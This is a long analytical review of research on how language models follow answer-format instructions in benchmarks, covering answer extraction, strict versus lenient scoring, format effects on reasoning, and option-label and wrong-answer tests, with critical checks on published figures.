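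Whether the first kind of reply is invalid depends on the test. A user who reads only the last line gets "Africa", so a scorer could reasonably mark the reply as an ordinary wrong answer.

A more serious problem is that an extractor may answer the question instead of extracting the model's answer. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder replies that listed all the options and said that one was correct, without saying which. On MMLU-Redux, the larger xFinder model chose an option for 58.9% of one set of these replies, and 68.2% of its choices were right. A model that never chose an answer would have scored about 40% (0.589 × 0.682). The smaller xFinder model chose an option for up to 96.9% of such replies, but its choices were only about as accurate as chance.

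One way to limit this risk is to use models only where patterns fail. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If the patterns found no clear answer, three language models voted on whether the reply was correct. For open-ended and fill-in-the-blank questions, the three models judged every reply. The whole system agreed with people on 95.33% of 200 replies. This percentage isn't corrected for chance agreement, so it isn't comparable with the kappas above. If half the replies were correct, it would correspond to a kappa of about 91.

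### Finding the answer in a long reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which gives a program that extracts the answer more chances to make a mistake. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared five extraction rules on the output of five open reasoning models on MMLU.

Only one extraction rule found the right label in a reply from Qwen3-32B that ended with "the correct answer is:" and the text of an option inside a mathematical box command. The strictest rule found nothing. Another took an answer from the middle of the reasoning, and a third returned the option's text, which can't match an answer key made of letters. A fourth took the last standalone capital letter from A to D and returned "C", which was a unit of measurement in the option's text.

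A model that boxes the text of the right answer instead of its label deserves the point on a knowledge test, but not on a test of instruction following, because the instructions required a label. Murthy and colleagues saw the reverse in KCIF, where models printed labels after being asked for text.

The choice of rule also changed the ranking. Under the strictest rule, Qwen3-8B came first, ahead of the 32B and 14B models. Under a broader version of that rule, the 14B model came first and the 8B model third. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B scored 3.3% under a strict rule and 89.6% under a broader one. A score of 3.3% is clearly too low to reflect the model's real ability, but a rule that lowers a score by five points could easily go unnoticed.

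To remedy this, Jo and colleagues give the question and the full reply back to the model, add "Answer:", and let it answer again briefly. For multiple-choice questions, the program can then compare the probabilities of the labels, as in closed-set scoring. This raised MMLU scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best rule for each model, and the three Qwen3 models ranked in order of size.

This second step might correct answers as well as extract them. Qwen3-32B's replies scored 86.9% when Gemma-3-1B, a very small model, performed the step and 87.1% when Qwen3-32B did. Gemma-3-1B is too small to have supplied those answers itself, so they must have come mostly from the replies. But the replies of R1-Llama-8B, a weaker reasoning model, scored 67.5% with Gemma-3-1B and 72.5% with Qwen3-8B. Either Qwen3-8B was better at extracting answers from those replies or it answered some of the questions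 itself. The method also produces an answer when the reasoning never finished, which happened in 3 to 7% of replies.

### Answer only, or a short explanation first

Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, compared two ways of asking for a label. They gave four models 500 science questions from ARC-Challenge. One prompt used chain-of-thought wording but allowed only the answer in the output. The other allowed up to four short steps of reasoning, followed by a last line with four hash signs and the letter. They scored the replies with a strict extraction rule and also with a second program that searched for the answer differently:

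| Prompt | Strict rule | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.9% | 72.9% |
| Short reasoning, then a final line | 89.3% | 92.0% |

Scores on the prompts differ by 31 points under the strict rule and by 19 under the second program, so about 12 points of the gap depend on how the program reads the replies. Most of the remaining 19 points probably come from the chance to reason, although the prompts also differ in wording.

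The strict rule failed to find an answer in only 3.3% of the answer-only replies. It must therefore have taken the wrong letter from many others, and those replies look like wrong answers in the results. Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model that tends to write out its reasoning, is the extreme case. With the plainest prompt, it scored 30.3% on ARC-Challenge under strict scoring and 84.9% when a lenient program searched the whole reply. The strict program had found a letter in every reply. The lenient figure may be too high, because searching the whole reply can pick up a letter the model mentioned but didn't choose.

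Faults in a test can also raise scores. Phi-4-Reasoning got 99.6% on a version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, in which the right option was always A. After Manik and Wang shuffled the options and corrected the prompt and the rule for extracting answers, it got 10.0%, less than the 23.8% it would have got by always answering A on the shuffled version.

### Whether a required format makes the reasoning worse

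If a format requirement makes a model choose the wrong answer, even a perfect scorer can't recover the point. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that this happens. They gave five models reasoning problems and asked for replies in plain text or in JSON, XML or YAML, three standard data formats. They used a language model to find the final answers, to keep extraction errors out of the results. Scores on reasoning tasks generally fell, and stricter requirements usually lowered them more.

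One task, joining the last letters of several words, closely resembles some of KCIF's instructions. Llama-3-8B scored 38 points lower on this task when answering in JSON than in plain text, though only 0.15% of its JSON replies were unreadable.

Other results have simpler explanations. When OpenAI's JSON mode forced GPT-3.5 to produce valid JSON on the letter task, every reply put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't help. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% on GSM8K when asked for any JSON, but 23.4% when the prompt specified the fields. Tam and colleagues report that 60% of its JSON replies on that dataset failed to parse, which would account for nearly all of the drop. On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat plain text.

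Kurt disputed the conclusion in *Say What You Mean*, a November 2024 post on the blog of .txt, which sells software for enforcing output formats. A later causal analysis, cited in Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), found no effect of format in 43 of 48 cases.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurements, covering ten models on mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats. All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average, by 1 to 7 points when the prompt only asked for the format. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average. Enforcing the format during generation, by blocking every token that would break it, usually added less to the loss than the request itself did.

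Part of the measured loss again came from the scorer, in this case about a third. Lee and colleagues first scored the mathematics problems with a fixed program, which rejected "10%" when the key had "10", and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" when it had "3,5,7". These mismatches were more common in structured replies than in plain text. When a language model compared the answers instead, the average loss on these problems fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

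Fan found much larger losses on 100 hard competition problems, using a long prompt that required many JSON fields. To separate the format from the length of the instructions, Fan also wrote a prose prompt that asked for the same content without JSON:

| Model | Short prompt | Long prose prompt | Long JSON prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
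| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Fan argues that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, so a model with capacity to spare loses nothing. Most of Haiku's drop has a simpler cause, the 2,048-token limit on replies, which 49% of its JSON replies reached. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini's results fit Fan's explanation better, because none of its replies reached the limit and raising it barely helped.

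The evidence that strong models are unaffected is weaker. Sonnet scored 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the long JSON test, while its scores on the other repeated prompts held steady. Fan attributes the change to the company's service, but it is still doubtful that Sonnet is unaffected. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on another set of competition problems, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

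Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's study but none in Lee and colleagues' study, which asked for only two fields, reasoning and answer, and allowed 8,192 tokens. When Fan tried a short JSON prompt with one field for reasoning, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly above its score without JSON. The large loss evidently came from Fan's long list of fields and token limit, and JSON itself lowered Haiku's score little or not at all.

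### The whole reply or only the last line

In these experiments, the format instruction applied to the whole reply, including the reasoning. KCIF lets a model reason in any form and applies the instruction only to the text after "Response:". Manik and Wang likewise apply theirs only to the final line.

There is good evidence that this second kind of requirement lowers scores much less. When Fan told Haiku to solve the problem in ordinary prose and then convert the solution to JSON, its score rose from 54% to 82%. Lee and colleagues used one request for the answer and another for the conversion. Compared with asking for both at once, this significantly improved results for 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened them for two. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proposed doing both steps in a single reply. The model writes freely until it produces a set trigger, after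 which the software enforces the format.

A short format can still lower accuracy if it leaves no room to reason. GPT-4o scored 17% on Fan's problems when the JSON could contain only the answer, and 59% when it also had a field for reasoning.

The damage that formats do to reasoning therefore probably explains little of KCIF's losses, because a model can work out that the answer is "desks" before it starts changing the letters. KCIF's limit of 1,024 tokens is more likely to be a problem. It is half the limit that cut short so many of Haiku's replies, though KCIF's questions are mostly easier.

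### When a scorer should be strict

Suppose a prompt asks for "Answer:" and a letter, and the right option is C, "arid and parched". A person and a program that reads only the requested form would treat these replies differently:

| Reply | What a person learns | What the program reads |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: C | The model chose C | C |
| The most probable answer may be C. | The model chose C | nothing |
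| arid and parched | The model chose C | nothing |
| Answer: D | The model chose D | D |

If the aim is to measure knowledge, the program is wrong in the second and third rows. It understates what some models know more than others, which is why the ranking of the three Qwen3 models depended on the rule. The MMLU dispute of 2023 had a similar effect on a public leaderboard.

If the reply goes straight into other software, the strict score is the relevant one, because the software can't use a right answer it can't read. Strict scoring can also change which method looks better. In Lee and colleagues' tests of open-weight models, enforcing the format lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 55.7% but raised the share of replies in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%. If valid replies were right as often as invalid ones, the share that was both right and valid rose from about 32% to 51%.

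A test like KCIF can be lenient about where its program finds the answer, as KCIF is when "Response:" is missing, but it must be strict about the answer itself. Model-based extraction is therefore risky, because an extractor that has seen the instruction might carry it out itself, and asking the tested model to answer again gives it a second chance to comply. It is safer to score the same replies both strictly and leniently, and have people read a sample of those where the two scores differ.

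## October 2025 and July 2026: tests that change one instruction at a time

Many of KCIF's attached instructions test both whether a model does what the prompt asks and whether it can spell, sort or format the answer. Two later studies chose requests that need much less skill, and changed only the instruction or the option labels while keeping the question the same. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (Lim and Lim, 2025) varied the labels, so a model had to print "B", "2" or "II" for the same option. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) asked models for a wrong option, the opposite sentiment or twice the right number.

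### Three sets of labels for the same options

Lim and Lim tested 20 instruction-tuned open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. One question asks which structure collects urine in the body, with the options bladder, kidney, ureter and urethra. They instruct the model to pick the correct option and respond with only the letter. In two other versions, they label the options with numbers or Roman numerals and change the instruction to match. They count an output as correct only if it exactly matches the right label.

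| Labels | MMLU, mean accuracy | Models below chance (25%) | MMLU-Pro, mean accuracy | Models below chance (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 42.16% | 5 | 22.33% | 6 |
| Numbers | 63.06% | 0 | 35.50% | 0 |
| Roman numerals | 32.62% | 10 | 20.17% | 9 |

The questions and answer texts were the same in all three versions, so missing knowledge can't explain why models scored 21 points lower on MMLU with letters than with numbers.

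The averages combine very different results from individual models. Qwen2.5-32B scored between 78.7% and 79.9% on MMLU with all three sets of labels, and the scores of OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, varied as little. Llama-3.1-70B scored 80.6% with numbers, 47.5% with letters and 8.4% with Roman numerals. Microsoft's two Phi-3 models scored about 64% with numbers and almost zero with the other labels.

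### How many outputs were labels at all

A model can lose the point by printing the wrong label or by printing something that isn't a permitted label. To tell these apart, Lim and Lim counted the share of outputs inside the permitted set, whether right or wrong. If $V$ is this share, then under exact match

$$\text{accuracy}=V\times P(\text{right}\mid\text{valid label})$$

Accuracy can therefore never be higher than $V$. These are results for MMLU-Pro, with the last column calculated from the two before it:

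| Model | Accuracy, numbers | Accuracy, letters | Valid outputs, letters | Right among valid letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 14.37% | 12.29% | 99.90% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.56% | 3.94% | 7.07% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.95% | 40.81% | 84.73% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.37% | 8.37% | 15.00% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.09% | 25.28% | 32.15% | 79% |

OLMo-2-1B almost always printed a letter but was right only slightly more often than chance, so its problem was knowledge. Llama-3.1-70B usually failed to print a valid letter, but most of the valid letters it did print were right. Out of every 100 Llama outputs, about 25 were right, 7 were valid but wrong, and 68 were not valid letters.

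The 79% overstates Llama-3.1-70B's knowledge, since it got only 53% right with numbers, when all its outputs were valid. It seems to have output letters more often on questions that were easier for it. If it picked the right answer equally often with letters and numbers, about 28 of the 68 invalid outputs would have been correct in a valid format, which accounts for the whole gap between its letter and number scores.

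Many of the invalid outputs were numbers. The prompt asked for a letter, but Qwen2.5-3B printed a valid letter 7% of the time and a letter or a number 97% of the time, so about 90% of its outputs were numbers. Lim and Lim conclude that models have a strong bias towards numerals. A person might read "3" as option C, but on a mathematics question it could also be the numerical answer. The Phi-3 models almost never printed a letter or a number.

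### Table entries that contradict each other

For the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model, Lim and Lim report 30.45% accuracy with letters on MMLU-Pro but 0.00% valid outputs. Under exact match, at least 30.45% of outputs would have to be valid to reach that accuracy.

The accuracy figure is probably the misprint. Lim and Lim report an average accuracy of 22.33% for letters, but the 20 printed accuracies average 23.86%. Replacing 30.45% with zero brings the average to 22.34%. They also count six models below chance, which is correct only if this model is one of them. The model's scores with numbers and Roman numerals don't fit the other figures in the table either, so the mistake seems to affect all the Phi-3 entries for MMLU-Pro. Lim and Lim appear to have calculated the reported averages from the correct values.

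Another error did affect an average. Llama-3.3-70B is listed as scoring 53.09% with Roman numerals on MMLU-Pro, even though only 16.50% of its outputs were valid. The table gives the same 53.09% as Llama-3.1-70B's score with numbers, so someone may have copied it into the wrong cell. If the valid share is right, the mean for Roman numerals is at most about 18.3%, not 20.17%.

Neither problem affects the MMLU averages, which match the individual scores.

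### Removing the instruction or the options

In a second experiment, Lim and Lim deleted the instruction and kept the question, the labelled options and the final "Answer:". They tested 17 models, leaving out the three largest. Mean MMLU accuracy fell by 5.7 points with letter labels, 1.9 with numbers and 10.8 with Roman numerals. With letters, Qwen2.5-7B lost 33 points, while Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 15.

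These losses show that the instruction helps, but they aren't failures to follow it. When the prompt doesn't ask for a bare label, "A. Bladder" is a good answer, but exact-match scoring still gives it zero.

A third experiment kept the instruction and the labels but deleted the answer texts, leaving only "A.", "B.", "C." and "D." A model that picks any permitted label should score about 25% on MMLU by chance. Average scores were 13.9% with letters, 23.3% with numbers and 13.0% with Roman numerals. Dividing each score by 25% gives rough estimates of 56%, 93% and 52% for the share of responses that used a permitted label.

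Knowledge can't help a model choose between empty options, so this tests compliance almost entirely. But a model might reasonably reply that the options are missing, or write "bladder" because it answers the question. Lim and Lim treat scores below chance as proof that models can't carry out a simple instruction, but that conclusion is too strong when the instruction no longer makes sense.

### Adding three examples

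Lim and Lim's last experiment put three worked examples before each question, each answered in the required form. On MMLU-Pro, mean accuracy rose by 3.1 points with letters and 3.3 with Roman numerals, and fell by 0.2 with numbers. None of these changes was statistically significant across the 20 models. They conclude that examples don't solve the problem.

The examples helped some models a great deal, though. Llama-3.1-8B's share of valid letters rose from 15% to 79%, and its accuracy from 8% to 35%. Llama-3.1-70B's valid share rose from 32% to 68%, and its accuracy from 25% to 41%. These models could evidently print letters but often didn't when given only the instruction. The Phi-3 models still printed almost no valid letters.

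The doubtful score for Llama-3.3-70B affects this comparison too. Lim and Lim report that examples lowered its accuracy with Roman numerals by 10 points, to about 43%, while its share of valid outputs rose from 16.5% to 89.7%. If its accuracy without examples was no higher than 16.5%, the examples raised it by at least 26 points.

### Why the result for letters needs caution

Letters are the usual labels in multiple-choice tests, so it is surprising that so many models failed to print them. Other studies found much smaller problems. In KCIF, by Murthy and colleagues, the same Phi-3 model scored 72% when it had to print a label, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 79%. KCIF took its questions from five datasets, let models reason first, and searched each reply for the answer. When Molfese and colleagues asked for "Answer: [label]", their search patterns failed on only 0.6% of the replies.

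Strict matching probably explains part of the difference, since Lim and Lim give zero to a reply such as "B. Kidney" even though the choice is clear. But strict matching can't explain why Qwen2.5-3B printed numbers, because a flexible program that looks for a letter would reject those too.

Lim and Lim also compressed all their models to 4 bits per weight to run them on a single graphics card, while Murthy and colleagues ran open models at 16 bits. Each model had the same compression with all three sets of labels, so a general loss of ability wouldn't produce the gaps. But compression could damage one output format more than another, as Abbas and colleagues found when they compared cloze scoring with labels. Lim and Lim didn't repeat the test with uncompressed models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

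The small samples matter less. Lim and Lim tested the three largest models on only 5% of the questions, or about 600 from MMLU-Pro. At that size, chance could move a score of 25% by about 3.5 points in either direction, far less than the 28-point gap between letters and numbers for Llama-3.1-70B.

Closed-set scoring offers another check, because it makes invalid outputs impossible. Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, used it to compare label styles on MMLU with five older open models:

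| Model | Letters | Numbers | Lower-case Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 36.5% | 37.6% | 25.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 50.1% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.1% | 59.9% | 58.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.3% | 56.5% | 43.2% |

Letters and numbers gave similar scores, which suggests that the loss with letters in Lim and Lim's study came mainly from invalid outputs. Mistral-7B still scored 15 points lower with Roman numerals than with letters, so it must have chosen the wrong label more often. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may confuse "i" with the pronoun "I". The result also fits Wong and colleagues' finding that models choose an option before they connect it to its label.

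The large gaps don't seem to extend to the strongest recent models. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) compared Latin letters, Cyrillic letters and numbers as labels on 400 legal questions in Ukrainian. With the full questions, GPT-5.6 scored between 95.7% and 96.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 between 73.8% and 76.5%, and Amazon's Nova Pro between 57.0% and 58.3%. No model replied with a Latin letter when the labels were Cyrillic. The test didn't include Roman numerals, but the models showed no sign of a general preference for numbers.

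### Asking for a wrong answer

Printing "II" for "B" changes only the name of the answer. Farajidizaji and Raina used instructions that conflict with the usual aim of a task, to see whether models would give the familiar right answer anyway. They tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on three datasets for each of three tasks:

| Task | Normal instruction | Conflicting instruction |
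|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Choose the right option | Choose a wrong option |
| Sentiment | Say whether a text is positive or negative | Give the opposite of the true sentiment |
| Arithmetic word problems | Give the answer | Give twice the answer |

The sentiment task is similar to Li and colleagues' 2023 test with swapped class names. For every task, Farajidizaji and Raina wrote three versions of each instruction and averaged the results. The most direct version for multiple choice was "Answer the multiple-choice question incorrectly." In a longer version, the model had to work out the right option and then select an incorrect one.

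They call their main measure the Instruction-Following Failure Rate. It counts only items that the model answered correctly under the normal instruction, and gives the share of these on which it still printed the right answer under the conflicting one:

$$F=\frac{\text{items with the right answer under both instructions}}{\text{items with the right answer under the normal instruction}}$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions twice, with these results:

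| | Right option when asked for a wrong one | Wrong option when asked for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the normal instruction | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong under the normal instruction | 5 | 15 |

The failure rate is 60 / 80, or 75%. The 20 questions in the bottom row don't count, because the model may have chosen a wrong option there through lack of knowledge. KCIF's averages aren't enough for this calculation, which requires both results for each question.

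### Failure rates by model size

On multiple-choice questions, the failure rate fell sharply between the small and large models. RACE-Middle consists of reading questions for middle-school pupils, while ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA cover science:

| Model | RACE-Middle, normal accuracy | RACE-Middle, failure rate | ARC-Challenge, failure rate | OpenBookQA, failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70.15% | 95.72% | 79.75% | 70.63% |
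| Qwen3.5-2B | 81.11% | 97.97% | 92.06% | 83.64% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.62% | 80.74% | 36.06% | 30.80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.76% | 25.09% | 20.06% | 15.73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.01% | 4.15% | 0.53% | 1.38% |

Under the normal instruction, the 4B model was almost as accurate as the 27B model on RACE-Middle. But when asked for a wrong answer, it gave the right one about 20 times as often as the 27B model did, a difference that an ordinary accuracy test would not show.

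Failure rates rose from the 0.8B to the 2B model on all three datasets. Lucky guesses may partly explain this, because a model that guesses again under the new instruction can seem to comply. The 0.8B model answered 57% of OpenBookQA questions correctly under the normal instruction, and if it guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, about a quarter of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) told models that another source had chosen a particular wrong option, and counted how often a model switched to it after first choosing the right one. They likewise describe this as a measure of unstable answers and warn that a right first answer doesn't prove that the model knew it.

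The wording of the instruction also had a large effect on the mid-sized models. When asked for the opposite sentiment on sentences from financial news, Qwen3.5-9B failed 57% of the time on average. Farajidizaji and Raina report such a wide spread that one of the three wordings must have produced a failure rate below 10% and another above 80%. The 27B model's failure rate averaged 2.4% on the same sentences.

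### What random choice would give

A model that picked one of four options at random when asked for a wrong one would have a failure rate of 25%. Let $x$ be the share of questions on which a model ignores the instruction and $y$ the share on which it picks at random. If it deliberately avoids the right option on all the others, then

$$F=x+\frac{y}{4}$$

The 9B model's rate of 25.09% on RACE-Middle doesn't by itself show that the model avoided the right option. The rate would be about the same whether the model picked at random every time or ignored the instruction on a quarter of the questions and followed it on the rest.

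The results for the 2B and 27B models are clearer. The 2B model must have ignored the instruction on at least 97% of the questions it had answered correctly. The 27B model's failure rate was 4.15%, so even if random choice caused all its failures, it deliberately avoided the right option on at least 83% of the questions it had answered correctly. For sentiment, which has only two possible answers, random choice would pick the right one 50% of the time.

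### Doubling a number and the MultiArith exception

In the arithmetic task, the program checks only whether the model printed the original answer. If the answer to a problem is 12, the model should print 24, but other outputs also avoid a failure:

| Output | What it suggests | Counted as a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The model ignored the instruction | yes |
| 24 | The model followed the instruction | no |
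| 22 | The model tried to double the answer and made a mistake | no |
| 7 | The model solved the problem wrongly | no |

A low failure rate therefore doesn't show that a model doubled the number correctly. The 2B model's failure rate was 24% on the word problems in the MAWPS dataset and 98% on RACE-Middle. It solved only 40% of the MAWPS problems under the normal instruction, so it may often have avoided a failure by getting the arithmetic wrong. KCIF's instruction to add one is stricter, since a model gets the point only if it gives the right answer plus one.

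This also complicates the main exception to the trend with model size. On MultiArith, a set of 180 word problems, the failure rate rose from 5.19% for the 9B model to 17.73% for the 27B model. The 27B model solved about 175 of the problems (97%) under the normal instruction, and it still gave the original answer to about 31 of those under the changed one. It clearly ignored the changed instruction some of the time, but the 9B model didn't necessarily follow it better, because it solved only 78% of the problems normally and more of its outputs may have been wrong numbers, which don't count as failures. A program could check this by comparing the outputs with twice the right answer.

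### The limits of closed-set scoring

Farajidizaji and Raina used closed-set scoring for multiple choice and sentiment, which rules out format failures. In the failures they report on these tasks, the right answer was still the most probable of the permitted ones. For arithmetic, they let the model write a reply and extracted the last number.

The disadvantage is that the first token can indicate a different answer from the one the model then writes, as it often did for Llama2-7B-Chat. Farajidizaji and Raina also turned off the models' thinking mode, so a model had to find the right option and choose a different one before printing anything. Some failures may therefore come from having to do both steps at once, and a model that could write out its reasoning might do better.

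Results for larger models support this. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which a model answers several easy questions and must get a set number of them wrong. On the English version, Qwen3-235B scored 22% without thinking, and the thinking model of the same size scored 58%. The task also requires counting, and an AI judge marks the replies, so the scores aren't comparable with Farajidizaji and Raina's. But they show that a model with far more than 27 billion parameters can still fail to give wrong answers on request.

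### What each design can isolate

The label test, the wrong-answer test and KCIF each exclude some explanations for a lost point and leave others open:

| Explanation | Lim and Lim | Farajidizaji and Raina | KCIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Can't explain gaps between label styles | Mostly excluded by counting only items answered correctly before | Part of the joint score, though the error lists identify some cases |
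| Ignored instruction | Often appears as an invalid label | Appears as the usual right answer | Often appears as a label or unchanged text |
| Operation too difficult | Unlikely, apart from matching options to labels | Possible without written reasoning | Likely for reversal and alternate case |
| Fault in the scorer | Strict matching rejects some clear answers | Wrong numbers avoid a failure in the doubling task | Some prompts are ambiguous and some keys doubtful |

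Lim and Lim's test is best at finding format failures, because the share of valid labels doesn't depend on the answer key. It can't show whether a model that gave an invalid output had the right answer. Farajidizaji and Raina's test is better at showing that a model had the answer and gave it despite the instruction, but closed-set scoring can't detect format problems. KCIF is the hardest of the three to pass by accident, since most of its instructions have only one acceptable output, but its failures have more possible causes.

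Researchers could apply the conditional failure rate to KCIF without writing new prompts. They would take only the questions that a model answered correctly in the answer-text baseline and measure how often it failed to print the same text in capitals. This would remove most of the effect of missing knowledge. Since capitals are among the easiest changes to make and score, most of the remaining failures would come from the instruction itself.

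## 2025 to 2026: reasoning models and the newest scores

Developers train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 mostly by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems and similar tasks, or by having them imitate another model's reasoning. Neither method necessarily teaches a model to follow an instruction about commas or capitals. Long reasoning also changes the test, because thousands of tokens may separate an instruction from the answer it applies to. KCIF's 1,024-token limit would cut off many such replies before the answer.

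### Mathematics problems with constraints attached

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to reasoning models. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems, from primary-school word problems (the GSM8K dataset) to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). A third of the problems have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three. The 15 basic constraints resemble IFEval's and include a word limit, a required language, a ban on capital letters and a fixed closing phrase. A short program checks each constraint.

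Unlike IFEval, MathIF also has an answer key. Fu and colleagues report how often a model meets every constraint in a prompt and, separately, how often its final answer is right. These are some of their results for 23 models:

| Model | All constraints met | Right answer, no constraints | Right answer, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.71% | 71.43% | 64.29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.81% | 72.62% | 70.00% |
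| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.43% | 71.19% | 54.05% |
| QwQ-32B | 40.24% | 70.95% | 68.81% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 22.14% | 59.76% | 36.43% |

The R1-Distill models are smaller models trained on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 generated. Qwen3-14B had the best compliance of all 23 models, but it still broke at least one constraint in about half of the prompts. It met 67% of the individual constraints.

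The table doesn't give the joint score, which for Qwen3-14B could be anywhere from 15% to 51%. For four smaller models, Fu and colleagues sorted the replies by whether the answer was right and whether the model had met the constraints. Fewer replies succeeded at both than at only one, and they concluded that models often sacrifice one aim for the other.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model that usually fails at both aims will show the same pattern even if the two are unrelated. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the four, independent results would look like this:

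| | Constraints met | Constraints not met |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 8.1% | 28.4% |
| Wrong answer | 14.1% | 49.5% |

Only a joint score clearly below 8.1% would be evidence of a trade-off.

The drop in correct answers when constraints are added is better evidence that the two tasks interfere with each other. R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 23 points, while Qwen3-32B lost less than 3. For a model like R1-Distill-Llama-8B, dividing KCIF's joint score by the baseline score would understate conditional compliance.

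Part of the fall may come from the scoring. MathIF requires the final answer to match the key exactly, so a constraint on language or punctuation could cause a right answer to be marked wrong. Fu and colleagues broke down the results by dataset for four models, and the relative drop was larger on GSM8K, the easiest set, than on AIME, the hardest. We would expect the opposite if constraints mainly disrupted difficult reasoning.

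### Whether longer reasoning weakens compliance

Fu and colleagues grouped three models' replies by reasoning length and found that compliance fell as length rose. Length may not be the cause, because models tend to write more on harder problems, where compliance was also lower. The researchers therefore ran experiments that changed the reasoning directly.

In one experiment, researchers kept R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. On GSM8K, the share of constraints it met fell steadily as the number of additions rose from two to eight. The problems were the same throughout, so difficulty can't explain the fall. But the experiment used one small model, and text produced this way may differ from the model's ordinary long reasoning.

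In another, they trained the same model further on mathematics, with a different cap on reply length in each run. The model met all constraints on 19.0% of prompts after training with a cap of about 1,000 tokens and on 14.3% with a cap of 8,000, while its average accuracy on separate mathematics tests rose from 28.7% to 39.8%. This is weak evidence that a higher cap reduces compliance, because the difference is only 20 prompts out of 420 and the scores for the caps in between, 16.4% and 16.9%, don't decline steadily.

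The most informative experiment repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B then met all constraints on 59.3% of prompts, up from 43.8%, but its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model must have been able to follow many of the constraints it had previously broken. Repeating the constraints also made the reasoning longer, so compliance probably depends more on the distance between an instruction and the answer than on the length of the reasoning.

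Training on reasoning also made instruction following worse. Qwen2.5-7B met all constraints on 16.0% of prompts before training and 7.9% after training on another model's correct solutions, while its average mathematics score rose from 13.6% to 23.1%. The training examples were chosen for their correct answers, so they did little to preserve the model's ability to follow other requests.

However, among the 23 models, those that solved more problems also tended to meet more constraints. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, which introduced IFEval++, found that more reasoning effort usually helped models comply consistently, especially GPT-5-mini, although it made Qwen3-32B less consistent. A model's training probably affects compliance more than the amount it writes.

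### Instructions about the reasoning itself

A model that has to answer in capitals can reason in any format and capitalize the answer at the end. If the reasoning itself has to be in capitals, the model must use an unusual format from the first word, with no earlier stage to prepare. Training also tends to reward the final answer regardless of the reasoning's format.

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this second demand with 300 pairs of questions and instructions. The questions cover mathematics, science and common sense. The instructions require the model to reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use JSON, use only capitals or avoid commas. For comparison, the researchers applied the same instructions to an explanation in the visible reply, which the model writes after its reasoning.

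On average, six open models followed instructions in their visible explanations 57.3% of the time, but in their reasoning only 15.6% of the time. Qwen3-235B scored highest on visible explanations, at 78.7%, and scored 25.0% on reasoning. None of the six ever complied when told to reason in JSON or entirely in capitals.

Even 15.6% may overstate how often models follow instructions, because a model can pass some items while ignoring the instruction. Of the 52 items that set a language, 14 ask for English. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, stays under the word limit about a fifth of the time without being told to, so it would pass about 11 of the 53 word-limit items. If it always reasoned in English and ignored every instruction, it would still score about 8% (25 of 300).

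The prompt's wording, "Format your reasoning according to the following rule", may also cause some failures, because a model could take "your reasoning" to mean the explanation in its reply.

A small amount of training improved compliance with some instructions. Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples of compliant reasoning, which raised its overall compliance from 11% to 27%. On items that required capitals, compliance rose from zero to 35%. The model's accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. The model could therefore reason in capitals at least some of the time, but prompting alone had not made it do so.

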